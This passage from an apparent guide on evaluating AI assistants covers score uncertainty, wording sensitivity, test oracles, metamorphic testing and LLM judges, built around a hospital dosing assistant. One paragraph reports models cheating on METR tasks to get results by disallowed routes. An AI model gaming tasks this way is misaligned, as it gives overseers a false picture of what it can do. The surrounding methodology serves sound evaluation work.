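| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold only to 8 points, because each reduces only one kind of noise. When the true difference equals the threshold, the measured difference exceeds it only about half the time, so Miller's sample-size formula includes the chance of detection. He calculates that detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five takes about 970 independent questions, even with no prediction noise. In another of his examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest difference the test would usually detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

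Wang recommends averaging over repeated runs when comparing two models, while Zhou and colleagues found that averaging helped little when scoring one. Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of *D* and none of *P*, so *P*/*D* is higher for the difference between their scores than for the score of one model. Wang's finding also comes mostly from higher temperatures. A hospital that wants to know whether a new version of its assistant beats the old one should therefore run both several times on the same questions. If it wants to know how accurate the new version is, writing more questions would often help more than repeating runs.

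Wang's results come only from tests with right and wrong answers, and they don't account for related questions. With enough runs, even a tiny, steady advantage will become statistically significant, so the testers still have to decide how large a difference would matter on the ward.

### When the test is small

The 1.96 in the confidence interval comes from the *normal distribution*, the bell curve that approximates how averages of many independent results are distributed. The approximation is poor when there are few questions. If the assistant gets 19 out of 20 right, the usual formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%. A perfect score gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that 20 questions leave no uncertainty.

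Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the problem also affects less extreme scores. They simulated 80,000 small tests of models whose true accuracy they knew and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. On tests with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. *Bootstrap* intervals, which are calculated by resampling the observed results many times, also fell short.

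For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for the normal approximation. One is the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that always stays between 0 and 100%. For 19 out of 20, it runs from 76% to 99%. The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and updates on the results. For related questions and paired comparisons, only the Bayesian methods performed well on small tests. The simulations favour these methods somewhat, because the data came from the statistical models that the methods assume. When Bowyer and colleagues varied the assumptions, the methods still generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

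Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works for tests with thousands of questions, which much of Miller's advice concerns. They argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large tests, so a tester doesn't have to guess how many questions the approximation needs. The choice makes little difference to the hospital's score of 180 out of 200, where the Wilson interval is 85% to 93% and the normal approximation gives 86% to 94%.

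### Average success and repeated success

A nurse who asks an AI assistant one question may care mainly about its average accuracy, but a ward that asks the same question every week needs a correct answer every time. If the assistant has a 90% chance of answering correctly and the runs are independent, its chance of being right eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

This calculation works for a single question but not for an average over questions of unequal difficulty. The earlier assistant, which always gets 156 questions right and has a 55% chance on each of the other 44, has an average accuracy of 90%. Its chance of getting any one of those 44 right eight times in a row is less than 1%, so its average rate of eight straight successes is 78%. An assistant with a 90% chance on every question has the same average accuracy but succeeds eight times in a row only 43% of the time. For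 a 90% average, the lowest possible rate is that 43%, and the highest is 90%, for an assistant that is always right on 180 questions and always wrong on 20.

The average rate of succeeding twice in a row is exactly *p̄*² + *D*. For a given average score *p̄*, a larger data variance *D* therefore raises this rate, though it also makes the score less precise. The consistency measure of Rabanser and colleagues, which equals 1 − 4*P*, also rises with *D* when the average score is fixed.

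*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of repeated success for agents called pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which suits programming problems where a test can pick out the attempt that worked. On simulated customer service for a shop, GPT-4o completed about 61% of tasks on one attempt and about 25% on eight in a row. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would be about 2%.

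Recent models show the same pattern over longer runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and passed all 20 on 47.5% of tasks. If every attempt had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have passed all 20 on only about 0.03% of tasks. Instead, it passed every attempt on 241 tasks and about 36% of attempts on the rest. Kimi K3 succeeded on 57.4% of attempts, nine points fewer than Claude Opus 5, but passed all 20 on only 17.6% of tasks, thirty points fewer. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B passed at least once on 89% of tasks and every time on only 11%.

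Estimating the chance of repeated success takes many attempts. If an agent succeeds in *c* out of *n* attempts, the standard estimate of pass^*k*, the chance that *k* attempts in a row all succeed, is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. For 8 successes in 10 attempts, *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates the chance of eight in a row as 1/45, or 2.2%, and treats this as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. But one more success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and one fewer would have lowered it to zero. The Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 49% to 94%, which puts the chance of eight in a row anywhere from 0.3% to about 63%. The estimate is correct on average, so it becomes useful over hundreds of tasks, but it is very imprecise for a single task.

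### What error bars leave out

None of these formulas detects scoring errors. Yao and colleagues' benchmark scores an agent largely by comparing the shop's final database with the expected one. They acknowledge that an agent could break the shop's policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass. The programming problems that Zhou and colleagues used have hidden tests that don't cover every case, so some programs that passed may have been wrong. Such errors recur in every run, and the standard error does not include them. If the hospital's testers took their answer key from last year's guide, and the maximum dose had since fallen for ten of the drugs, an assistant that followed the current guide would lose up to five points on every run.

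The formulas also assume that the questions match the operational profile. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 32% over five areas of business, with a standard error of 1.8 points. It scored 69% on retail but only 8% on car insurance, so a car insurer who relied on the average would greatly overestimate its performance. Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Repeated runs of one prompt also don't include any variation from rewording it.

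## Does a pass on one wording carry over to similar ones?

The hospital's testers ask the assistant "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult?" and get the right answer. A nurse on the ward types "paracetamol adult max per day". The testers can't try every wording, so they want a pass on one to count for the others.

In ordinary software testing, a pass on one input often carries over to similar ones. An *equivalence class* is a set of inputs that a program handles in the same way, so a test of one member can stand for them all. The hospital's dose calculator has two classes, weights below about 66.7 kg and weights above it. If a programmer had typed 51 mg per kilogram instead of 15, the calculator would give a wrong dose for every weight in the lower class, and a single test at 40 kg would expose the mistake. Testers can read the code to confirm that it has no special rule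 for patients who weigh 43 kg.

Testers can group questions by meaning, but they can't confirm that a language model treats all the questions in a group alike. Every token of a question enters the arithmetic, so two wordings produce different numbers at almost every step. Training tends to make the answers to similar questions similar, but nothing guarantees it. A rule that rewordings must get the same answer is a simple *metamorphic relation*, a relationship between outputs that testers can check without knowing the right answer.

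### Changing the layout, then the numbers

In early experiments, layout alone could change scores greatly. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied details such as the capitalization of a label, the punctuation after it, and whether the options had letters or Roman numerals. They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and the largest, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions.

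Layout could also change which model scored higher. In about 14% of cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout. These models are now old, and a gap between the best and worst scores describes only the extremes, so it grows as a tester tries more layouts.

Honarvar and colleagues changed the numbers in a question instead of its layout. They wrote 60 templates for programming problems, filled each with 100 sets of values to make a *question neighbourhood*, and ran every question five times at each of two temperatures. No model solved all 100 versions on all five runs for more than 27 of the 60 templates. In one template, the program had to count the rectangular blocks in a grid that contain exactly *p* numbers. Llama-3.1-405B wrote five correct programs when *p* was 107 and five wrong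 ones when it was 111. One of the wrong programs counted only the non-zero entries.

A model with a 50% chance of solving each version on any run would fail all five runs on about 3% of versions through bad luck. With an 80% chance, it would do so on only about one version in 3,000. Luck is therefore a likely explanation only for templates that a model finds hard throughout. GPT-4o's results also suggest that some of the gaps between versions are real. Raising the temperature from zero to the default halved the number of templates it solved perfectly, from 26 to 13, but barely changed the number where it solved some versions and failed every run of at least one other, from 21 to 19.

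Ran, Ma and colleagues found much steadier averages in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (August 2026). They wrote five rewordings of each of 436 textbook problems, and five versions with new numbers for 346 of them. They tested nine models, most of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 16 configurations. Each model had to write a program whose output was within 5% of the right answer. No configuration scored significantly differently on either kind of variant than on the originals, and the ranking of the models stayed nearly the same.

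This is consistent with the uneven neighbourhoods, because Ran and colleagues counted a set of five variants as passed if the model solved at least three. A model could fail two variants in every set and still pass every set. The study might also not detect a shift in average accuracy of less than about two points. It is good evidence that strong models solve the typical variant about as often as the original, but it can't show that they solve every variant.

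Ran and colleagues also built 67 problems in which one changed condition made the usual method wrong, for example by taking an approximation outside the range where it holds. Among problems that a model had solved in their original form, the failure rate on the changed version ranged from 3% to 36% across configurations. In these cases, the model treated two problems from different classes as if they were alike. The assistant would make the same mistake if it gave the standard maximum dose for a patient whose liver disease called for a lower one.

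### How much of a score is due to wording?

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates wording from other sources of error by varying several things at once and estimating a variance for each. With *N* questions, each asked in *V* wordings, a simplified version of the formula is

variance of the score = *Q*/*N* + *W*/*V* + *I*/(*NV*) + other terms

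*Q* is the variance between questions. *W* is the variance from wordings that raise or lower the whole score, and *I* is the variance from wordings that help on some questions and hurt on others. Adding questions doesn't reduce *W*/*V*. Suppose the choice of wording shifts the assistant's score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Combined with the standard error of 2.1 points from 200 questions, this gives a total standard error of 2.6 points. Using a hundred times as many questions in the same wording would reduce the total only to 1.5 points, though a tester who ignored wording would report 0.2.

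Messing applied the method to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt. All the wording terms together accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the score, and differences between questions for about 80%. On AILuminate, a safety test in which other models judge the answers, the wording that varied was in the instructions to the judges. On its own, this wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judges accounted for 43.8%. A further 12.4% came from instructions that affected some judges differently from others. Because only the judges' instructions varied, the AILuminate result doesn't show how an assistant responds to a nurse's phrasing.

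In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report that wording can account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. They paraphrased the questions in eight benchmarks or added typos, spaces, stray characters and extra phrases to them. They split the variance of the individual right-or-wrong results into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Since they ran each prompt only once, the second part may include variation unrelated to wording, and they call it an upper bound.

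The two estimates differ so much partly because Messing studied an average, while the other estimate divides up the variance of single answers. Suppose a model answers 180 of the hospital's 200 questions correctly with one wording, and also 180 with another, but misses a different 20. The score is the same, yet 40 answers have changed between right and wrong. Such changes largely cancel in an average but count in full in the variance of single answers. The hospital needs the average to compare models, but a nurse who asks one question in her own words is affected by the changes in single answers.

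Romanou and colleagues tested two leading models from 2025 alongside smaller ones. The table shows the percentage drop in score, relative to the original prompt, under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters | Added phrases | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
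| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos hurt the large models nearly as much as the small one, while paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. These results use the most harmful change in each group, so they exaggerate the typical effect. GPT-5 might also have done better with more reasoning. The newer GPT-5.5 with reasoning, the strongest configuration that Ran and colleagues tested, solved 97.6% of their problems, and rewording the problems made no significant difference. But their rewordings were clean prose, so the results don't show how the model handles a nurse's typing errors.

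### A wrong answer or a misread one?

Sometimes a model gives the right answer to a reworded question and the scoring software fails to recognise it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity arises this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, they first scored the open models by which option had the highest probability. Gemma-2's accuracy then ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answer and another model judged it, the standard deviation was only half a point. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the second method, but twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5.)

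This comparison changes both the way of getting an answer from the model and the way of marking it. Sclar and colleagues also scored by probability, so the criticism applies to their main results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the language model judge's, so stable rankings don't always require a language model as judge.

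One of Messing's prompts for MMLU left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many replies before they reached an answer. He excluded that prompt. If he had kept it and marked the cut-off replies as wrong, wording would have accounted for 70% of the variance instead of 2.7%.

Rigid scoring can account for huge swings in the average score, but many individual answers still depend on the wording when people do the marking. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence of stability. On the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. That share rose to 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

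To separate the two explanations, a tester could ask each question in several wordings, run each wording several times, and save the full answers. She would then mark every answer twice, once with the rigid rule and once with a judge that people have checked. If the differences between wordings disappear with the checked judge, the scoring caused them. If they remain, and are larger than the differences between runs of the same wording, the model is sensitive to wording. Hua and colleagues compared ways of scoring but had only one answer per prompt for people to mark. Messing repeated his runs but marked MMLU in only one way.

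Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that models become less sensitive to wording as they master a task. They gave nine open models each question in 24 configurations, which varied the wording, the worked examples, the temperature and random noise in the prompt. A question counted as consistent only if all 24 answers agreed. Across models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. When the models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy was 95–97% and consistency was 81–94%. If errors had fallen at random, consistency would have been 33–54%.

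Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that very high accuracy on a task suggests that a model is ready to be used for it, and that separate robustness tests may deserve less effort. But a hospital would still have reason to keep testing, because in the same results between 6% and 19% of these easy questions got more than one answer. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in consistency. On one set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

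### When has a tester tried enough?

For ordinary software, engineers can measure *code coverage*, the share of the program that their tests have run. The simplest version counts lines, and a stricter one checks that the tests have taken every branch. Aviation standards demand more of software whose failure could be catastrophic. *Modified condition/decision coverage* requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the dose calculator blocks a dose that is above the maximum unless a consultant has approved it. Three tests are enough:

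| Above the maximum? | Approved? | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No |

The middle row differs from the top row only in the dose, and the bottom row differs from the top row only in the approval. Each change alters the outcome, so both conditions matter. A decision with ten independent conditions can need as few as 11 tests, while testing every combination takes 1,024. Even full coverage doesn't prove that software is correct, because a line that has run may still be wrong, and no test can run a check that the programmer forgot to write.

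Code coverage is almost useless for the model itself, because the program that runs a language model repeats the same multiplications for every token. A single question about paracetamol runs nearly all of the program. Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed *neuron coverage* as a substitute in *DeepXplore* (2017), which tested networks that classify images and other data. A *neuron* is a unit in a network that computes one number, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose number exceeds a threshold on at least one test. DeepXplore searched for inputs that raised neuron coverage and made several networks disagree, and found many errors.

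Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that test sets with higher neuron coverage exposed fewer defects and contained less natural images, which casts doubt on the measure. One likely reason is that a neuron's effect, unlike that of a branch in a program, depends on how large its output is and on what the other neurons are doing. A threshold discards both, so two questions can push the same neurons over it and still get different answers.

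Xie, Song and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in *LeCov* (2024), which also measures coverage of attention and of the model's uncertainty. They used it to choose which tests to run first and to guide the search for new ones. Both uses are valuable, but their success doesn't show that a model with high coverage has few faults left.

A tester can instead keep track of which kinds of input she has tried. *perturber* (2026) catalogues 68 changes to a text that should preserve its meaning, grouped into 11 families, and gives each a fixed definition so that different studies can apply the same ones. The hospital could report which of these changes it had tried for which drugs. But the catalogue reflects people's ideas of how text varies, and a model that passes with all 68 might still respond differently to other changes or to combinations of these.

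The hospital can estimate a failure rate without equivalence classes by testing the model on a random sample of the questions nurses actually type. The sample would include their abbreviations and typing errors in the right proportions. The estimate would be sound even if the model behaved very differently on similarly worded questions, although a small sample would probably miss a wording that only one nurse in a thousand uses.

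## How can a tester decide whether an answer is correct?

Suppose the hospital collects 10,000 questions that nurses have typed and runs the assistant on all of them. To get a failure rate, somebody has to decide which answers are wrong. Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) calls programs "non-testable" if their output is impossible to check or takes unreasonable effort to check. Software engineers call the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones the *oracle problem*.

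*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 on test oracles, the means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. In 317 publications the oracle came from a formal specification, and in 245 it came from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 dealt with failures that are obvious in any program, such as a crash. The remaining 56 covered ways to reduce the work for people who have to check the output because no automatic oracle exists.

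Barr and colleagues define an oracle's mistakes by comparing it with an imaginary perfect oracle that always gives the right verdict. A real oracle is *sound* if every output it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts every correct output. In general, no oracle is both. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls accepting a wrong output a *miss* and rejecting a correct one a *false alarm*.

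Testers can easily make both mistakes when checking the assistant's answers. Suppose the guide's daily maximum for paracetamol is 4,000 mg, and the testers write software that rejects any answer containing a larger figure. "Take two 500 mg tablets every four hours" adds up to 6,000 mg a day, but the software accepts it because no single figure is too large. It also rejects sensible advice such as "Call the poisons service if the patient has taken 5,000 mg".

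A summary of a patient's history is harder to check than a maximum dose, which is a number, because nobody could list every acceptable summary. Terragni adds that the people who label answers may disagree about which are correct. Many requirements are also vague. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* gives the examples of being helpful and being faithful to the retrieved evidence, which are hard to turn into exact checks.

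### Reference answers and executable checks

The simplest method is to compare the answer with a stored correct one. Requiring an exact match works well for multiple-choice letters, but it rejects a correct sentence that differs from the stored one by one word. Testers can instead score how similar the two are, but they may then accept a wrong answer. If the correct answer recommends 100 mg, an otherwise identical answer that recommends 1,000 mg may score high even though the dose is ten times too large.

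An *executable check* runs code on the result. Dobslaw and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that operates Android apps. They told it to create a flashcard set named "Computer Science", and their sample test passes if the name appears on the final screen and the agent took fewer than 20 actions. An agent could pass by typing the name into the box without pressing OK. In ten runs with GPT-3.5, the agent created the set once, but that run would fail the test because it took exactly 20 actions. Dobslaw and colleagues present the test as a simplified example, but benchmarks that researchers rely on have similar faults.

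SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, which people screened beforehand. Software tests decide whether a model's change to the code solves each problem. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that models failed. But 82 problems are 16% of the set, far more than the gap in score between many pairs of leading models. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original fix may pass a flawed test that would reject a different, equally correct solution.

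A model can also pass a test by cheating, which means getting the result in a way the task was not meant to allow. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating attempts. The figure is higher if they count as successes than if they count as failures. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two larger figures are not firm measurements. More runs would not show which figure to use, because the choice depends on what should count as completing a task.

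### Comparing two answers

Testers can avoid the need for a right answer by using a metamorphic relation. Take the drug from the dose calculator, given at 15 mg per kilogram up to a maximum of 1,000 mg. A patient who weighs 40 kg also weighs 88.2 lb, so the assistant should give the same dose whichever unit the nurse types:

dose(*w* kg) = dose(2.205 × *w* lb)

The tester asks both questions and compares the answers, allowing a small difference for rounding. The table shows the results for a correct assistant and two faulty ones.

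| What the assistant does | Dose for 40 kg | Dose for 88.2 lb | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates correctly | 600 mg | 600 mg | Pass |
| Treats pounds as kilograms | 600 mg | 1,000 mg | Fail |
| Uses 20 mg per kilogram | 800 mg | 800 mg | Pass |

The test detects the confusion of units without anyone having to know that 600 mg is right. It misses the assistant that uses 20 mg per kilogram, because both its answers are wrong in the same way. An assistant that confuses the units also passes if the patient weighs 80 kg, or 176.4 lb, because both doses reach the 1,000 mg maximum.

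A different relation can expose the consistent error, but someone has to think of it first. If the tester changes the guide's figure from 15 to 10 mg per kilogram, the dose for a 40 kg patient should fall by a third. An assistant that uses 20 mg per kilogram from its training instead of the guide's figure will answer 800 mg both times and fail the test.

The survey defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition for correctness, so any violation indicates a fault. But a language model may also violate the relation because its answers vary between runs. If an assistant has a 95% chance of giving the right dose on each run, about 10% of pairs of runs will contain one right and one wrong answer (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), even when both questions are identical. The tester should therefore measure how often repeated runs of the same question disagree, then check whether the rate rises when the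 unit changes. A violation also doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers and applied 36 of them to three models, including a 2023 version of GPT-4, in about 560,000 tests. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests. In one case, GPT-4 was asked whether a text established that a man was performing. It answered correctly that the text left this open, but after a paraphrase it answered that he was performing.

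The violation rate depended heavily on the relation. One relation requires the model to reverse its answer when two names in a one-way relationship are swapped, so that "parent of" becomes "child of". The models violated it 80% of the time. They almost never violated another relation, which applies when one sentence implies a second and the second implies a third. It requires only that the model not call the first and third contradictory. This allows two of the three possible answers, so passing the test is poor evidence that a model reasons well about implication.

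When Cho and colleagues checked 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults. They had used a language model to write the paraphrases and other complex changes, and some of these altered the meaning. In other cases, the two answers differed but were both acceptable. For free text, the software treated two outputs as equivalent if their similarity score was above 0.8. Cho and colleagues chose their thresholds to catch about 75% of the real faults in a trial sample, so the method missed the rest. The relation between pounds and kilograms avoids most of these problems, because converting a weight doesn't change the question and software can compare two doses exactly.

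Cho and colleagues also had the correct answers to the original questions labelled. Checking the model's answers against these labels exposed more faults overall, but the metamorphic tests found failures that the labels had missed, a share Cho and colleagues put at 11%. A label covers only the original question, so it can't show that the model answers that question correctly but gets the paraphrase wrong.

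### A second model as judge

Testers increasingly use another language model to mark the answers. This model, called the judge, receives the question, the answer and some instructions, and returns a verdict or a score. Using a judge is much cheaper than paying a pharmacist, and it can recognise a correct answer even when the wording is unfamiliar. But like any language model, the judge can make mistakes, and its verdicts can vary between runs.

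Mughal and Bilal (2026) compared a model's verdicts with people's in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of research on test oracles. To find relevant studies, they had Claude Opus 4.8 sort 2,245 titles and abstracts, and told it to keep any that it couldn't confidently reject. Two people then sorted 385 of them without seeing the model's decisions. After the two had settled their differences, their decisions compared with the model's as follows.

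| | People kept | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model kept | 114 | 64 |
| Model rejected | 1 | 206 |

The model agreed with the people on 320 of the 385 records, or 83%. Some agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report *Cohen's kappa*, which is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement is about 52%, which makes kappa about 0.65. The two people agreed with each other on 90% of the records, with a kappa of 0.79. However, the 385 records included everything the model had kept but only a tenth of what it had rejected. If its other rejections were equally accurate, its agreement with the people would rise from 83% on these records to about 97% on the full set. A judge's agreement rate therefore depends on the mix of cases.

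The model's errors were also very one-sided, with 64 records wrongly kept and one wrongly rejected. Its instructions probably explain much of this imbalance. Dobslaw and colleagues found another bias when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate testing tools from the tools' documentation. Its general summaries largely matched the researchers' own, but it often mistook a passing mention for real support. For example, it gave tools partial credit for combining repeated runs when their documentation merely mentioned running a test more than once. A judge with this weakness might approve an answer that mentions the maximum dose and then recommends exceeding it.

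Judges also differ from one another, as Messing found with the safety test AILuminate. Testers can check a judge for some biases with metamorphic relations. For instance, a judge that picks the better of two answers should pick the same one when their order is swapped.

When failures are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than real failures. Suppose that 10 of the hospital's 10,000 answers exceed the maximum dose, and that the judge catches nine of them but also wrongly rejects 2% of the acceptable answers. It will reject about 209 answers, giving an estimated failure rate of 2.1% when the true rate is 0.1%. A pharmacist who rechecks those 209 will find the nine real failures and clear the rest, but she will miss the tenth because the judge accepted it.

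To look for failures that the judge missed, somebody has to recheck a sample of the answers it accepted. Mughal and Bilal did the equivalent when they included 207 of the model's 2,067 rejections among the records that people sorted. One of the 207 was a mistake, which suggests about nine more among the other 1,860, though the 95% confidence interval runs from none to 50. The hospital's failures are much rarer, so a random sample of 207 accepted answers would have only about a 2% chance of including the one that the judge missed.

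### Human raters

Barr and colleagues note that when no automatic oracle is adequate, the last resort is a person, who may know about expectations that nobody has written down. A pharmacist would notice that a dose below the printed maximum is still dangerous for a patient with liver disease. But checking the 10,000 answers at one minute each would take her about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

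People also disagree, even with written criteria. The two people who sorted the 385 records into "include", "maybe" and "exclude" disagreed on 71 of them, with a kappa of only 0.64. Two pharmacists would probably agree more often on whether a dose exceeds a printed figure than on whether a summary leaves out something important. The hospital can check this by having both mark the same sample separately. If they often disagree about summaries, the difference between two assistants' scores may depend on who marked them.

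### One run or many

Each of these methods can give a verdict on a single run or, for a metamorphic relation, on one group of related runs. Dobslaw and colleagues call an oracle that judges one output *atomic*, and one that applies an atomic oracle to several outputs and combines the verdicts *aggregated*. They regard metamorphic testing as a limited form of aggregation because its verdict depends on more than one run.

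The flashcard task shows why the number of runs matters. The agent created the set in one of ten runs with GPT-3.5 and in nine of ten with GPT-4o. A tester who saw only one run with each model would have had a 10% chance of seeing GPT-3.5 succeed and a 10% chance of seeing GPT-4o fail. Over all ten runs, GPT-3.5 fails whether the tester requires a majority of successes or allows no failures, while GPT-4o passes the first rule and fails the second.

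A tester can also run the judge several times on the same answer. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority verdict of five runs is right 94% of the time. This doesn't help with errors that the judge makes every time. If the judge uses 5,000 mg as the maximum when the correct figure is 4,000 mg, all five verdicts will probably be wrong.

Dobslaw and colleagues have extended their study of open-source testing tools from three to six: Opik, DeepEval, RAGAs, Promptfoo, Phoenix and Giskard. All six support exact checks and model judges. None explicitly supports combining results from repeated runs of the same test, or from runs with different prompts or settings, and none offers rules for turning the combined results into a verdict. Some tools report the share of questions that passed, but this doesn't show whether the answer to each question is stable across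 runs. Testers who need to know that must write the code themselves.

### Where an oracle's authority comes from

If the assistant's developer disputes a failed test, the hospital needs something to justify the verdict. Mughal and Bilal call this the oracle's *source of authority*, and they used it to classify 83 studies in which language models write or act as oracles for software. The table shows how many studies relied mainly on each source, with a possible example of each for the medicines assistant.

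| Source of authority | Example for the assistant | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A specification | The printed guide | 35 |
| The current system | Answers that the assistant gives now | 17 |
| The judging model's own knowledge | A maximum that the judge recalls from training | 17 |
| Criteria that a person supplies | A pharmacist's decision about this answer | 7 |
| A separate implementation | The conventional dose calculator | 5 |
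| An earlier version | Last month's assistant | 2 |
| Obvious failure | An empty reply | 0 |

The review excludes studies that test language models, so the counts don't show how people test assistants like the hospital's. But the distinction applies to those tests too. "Model as judge" describes how an oracle reaches its verdict, but not what it bases the verdict on. A judge that has the relevant page of the guide in its prompt can compare the dose with the printed maximum, and a pharmacist can check the comparison. A judge without the page has to rely on what it learned in training. If the judge and the assistant learned the same outdated maximum from similar data, the judge will approve the wrong dose.

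Of the 83 studies, 42 used oracles that needed no specification. Such oracles are useful for the many programs that have none, but they leave a tester with less to cite when someone challenges a verdict. Mughal and Bilal acknowledge that their ranking of sources by trustworthiness rests on conceptual argument rather than measurement. They also note that a defective specification can be worse than a well-tested second implementation. For example, last year's guide might be a worse authority than an up-to-date dose calculator.

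Testers can measure how well an oracle works by inserting known faults and counting how many it catches, which is called *mutation analysis*. Only 13 of the 83 studies checked their oracles this way, while 52 compared the oracle with one already accepted as correct. An oracle can closely resemble a good one and still accept incorrect behaviour. Weak or missing checks were a problem in 38 studies, while 11 reported checks so strict that they rejected correct behaviour.

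The hospital could take 200 answers that a pharmacist has confirmed, raise the dose above the maximum in half of them, and reword the other half without changing the meaning. If the judge accepts five of the 100 excessive doses and rejects two of the 100 harmless rewordings, its miss rate is about 5% and its false alarm rate about 2%. These rates apply only to the kinds of change the testers made. A judge that catches an excessive figure may still miss an excessive dose expressed as too many tablets.

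## Can a test show that a model reasons as people do?

Suppose the company that sells the hospital its assistant advertises that it "reasons like a pharmacist". A tester can check a dose against the printed guide, but this claim doesn't specify an output to check. The company could mean that the assistant gives the same answers as a pharmacist, makes the same kinds of mistake, works through the same steps, or handles unfamiliar cases equally well. An assistant that looked up every answer in an enormous table might match a pharmacist's answers without following any of the same steps, but it would fail if a nurse asked about a drug that wasn't in the table.

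### From a score to an ability

Social scientists call an ability such as reasoning a *construct*, a quantity that nobody can measure directly in the way they can measure height. Researchers have to infer it from test scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two checks to this inference that go back to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, which is *convergent validity*. They should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities, which is *discriminant validity*. The simplest mathematical version is a *latent factor model*:

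score on test *j* = *λ*ⱼ*θ* + *e*ⱼ

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *λ*ⱼ is how strongly test *j* depends on it, and *e*ⱼ is everything else that affects that test. If the scores and the ability all have a variance of 1 and the *e*ⱼ are independent, two tests with *λ* of 0.9 and 0.8 will have a correlation of 0.72. A high correlation suggests that the scores have a common cause, but that cause may not be the ability the tests are named after. If the same models were trained on two sets of mathematics problems, memorisation could raise their scores on both.

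To conclude from a high score that a model can reason, a tester has to assume three things:

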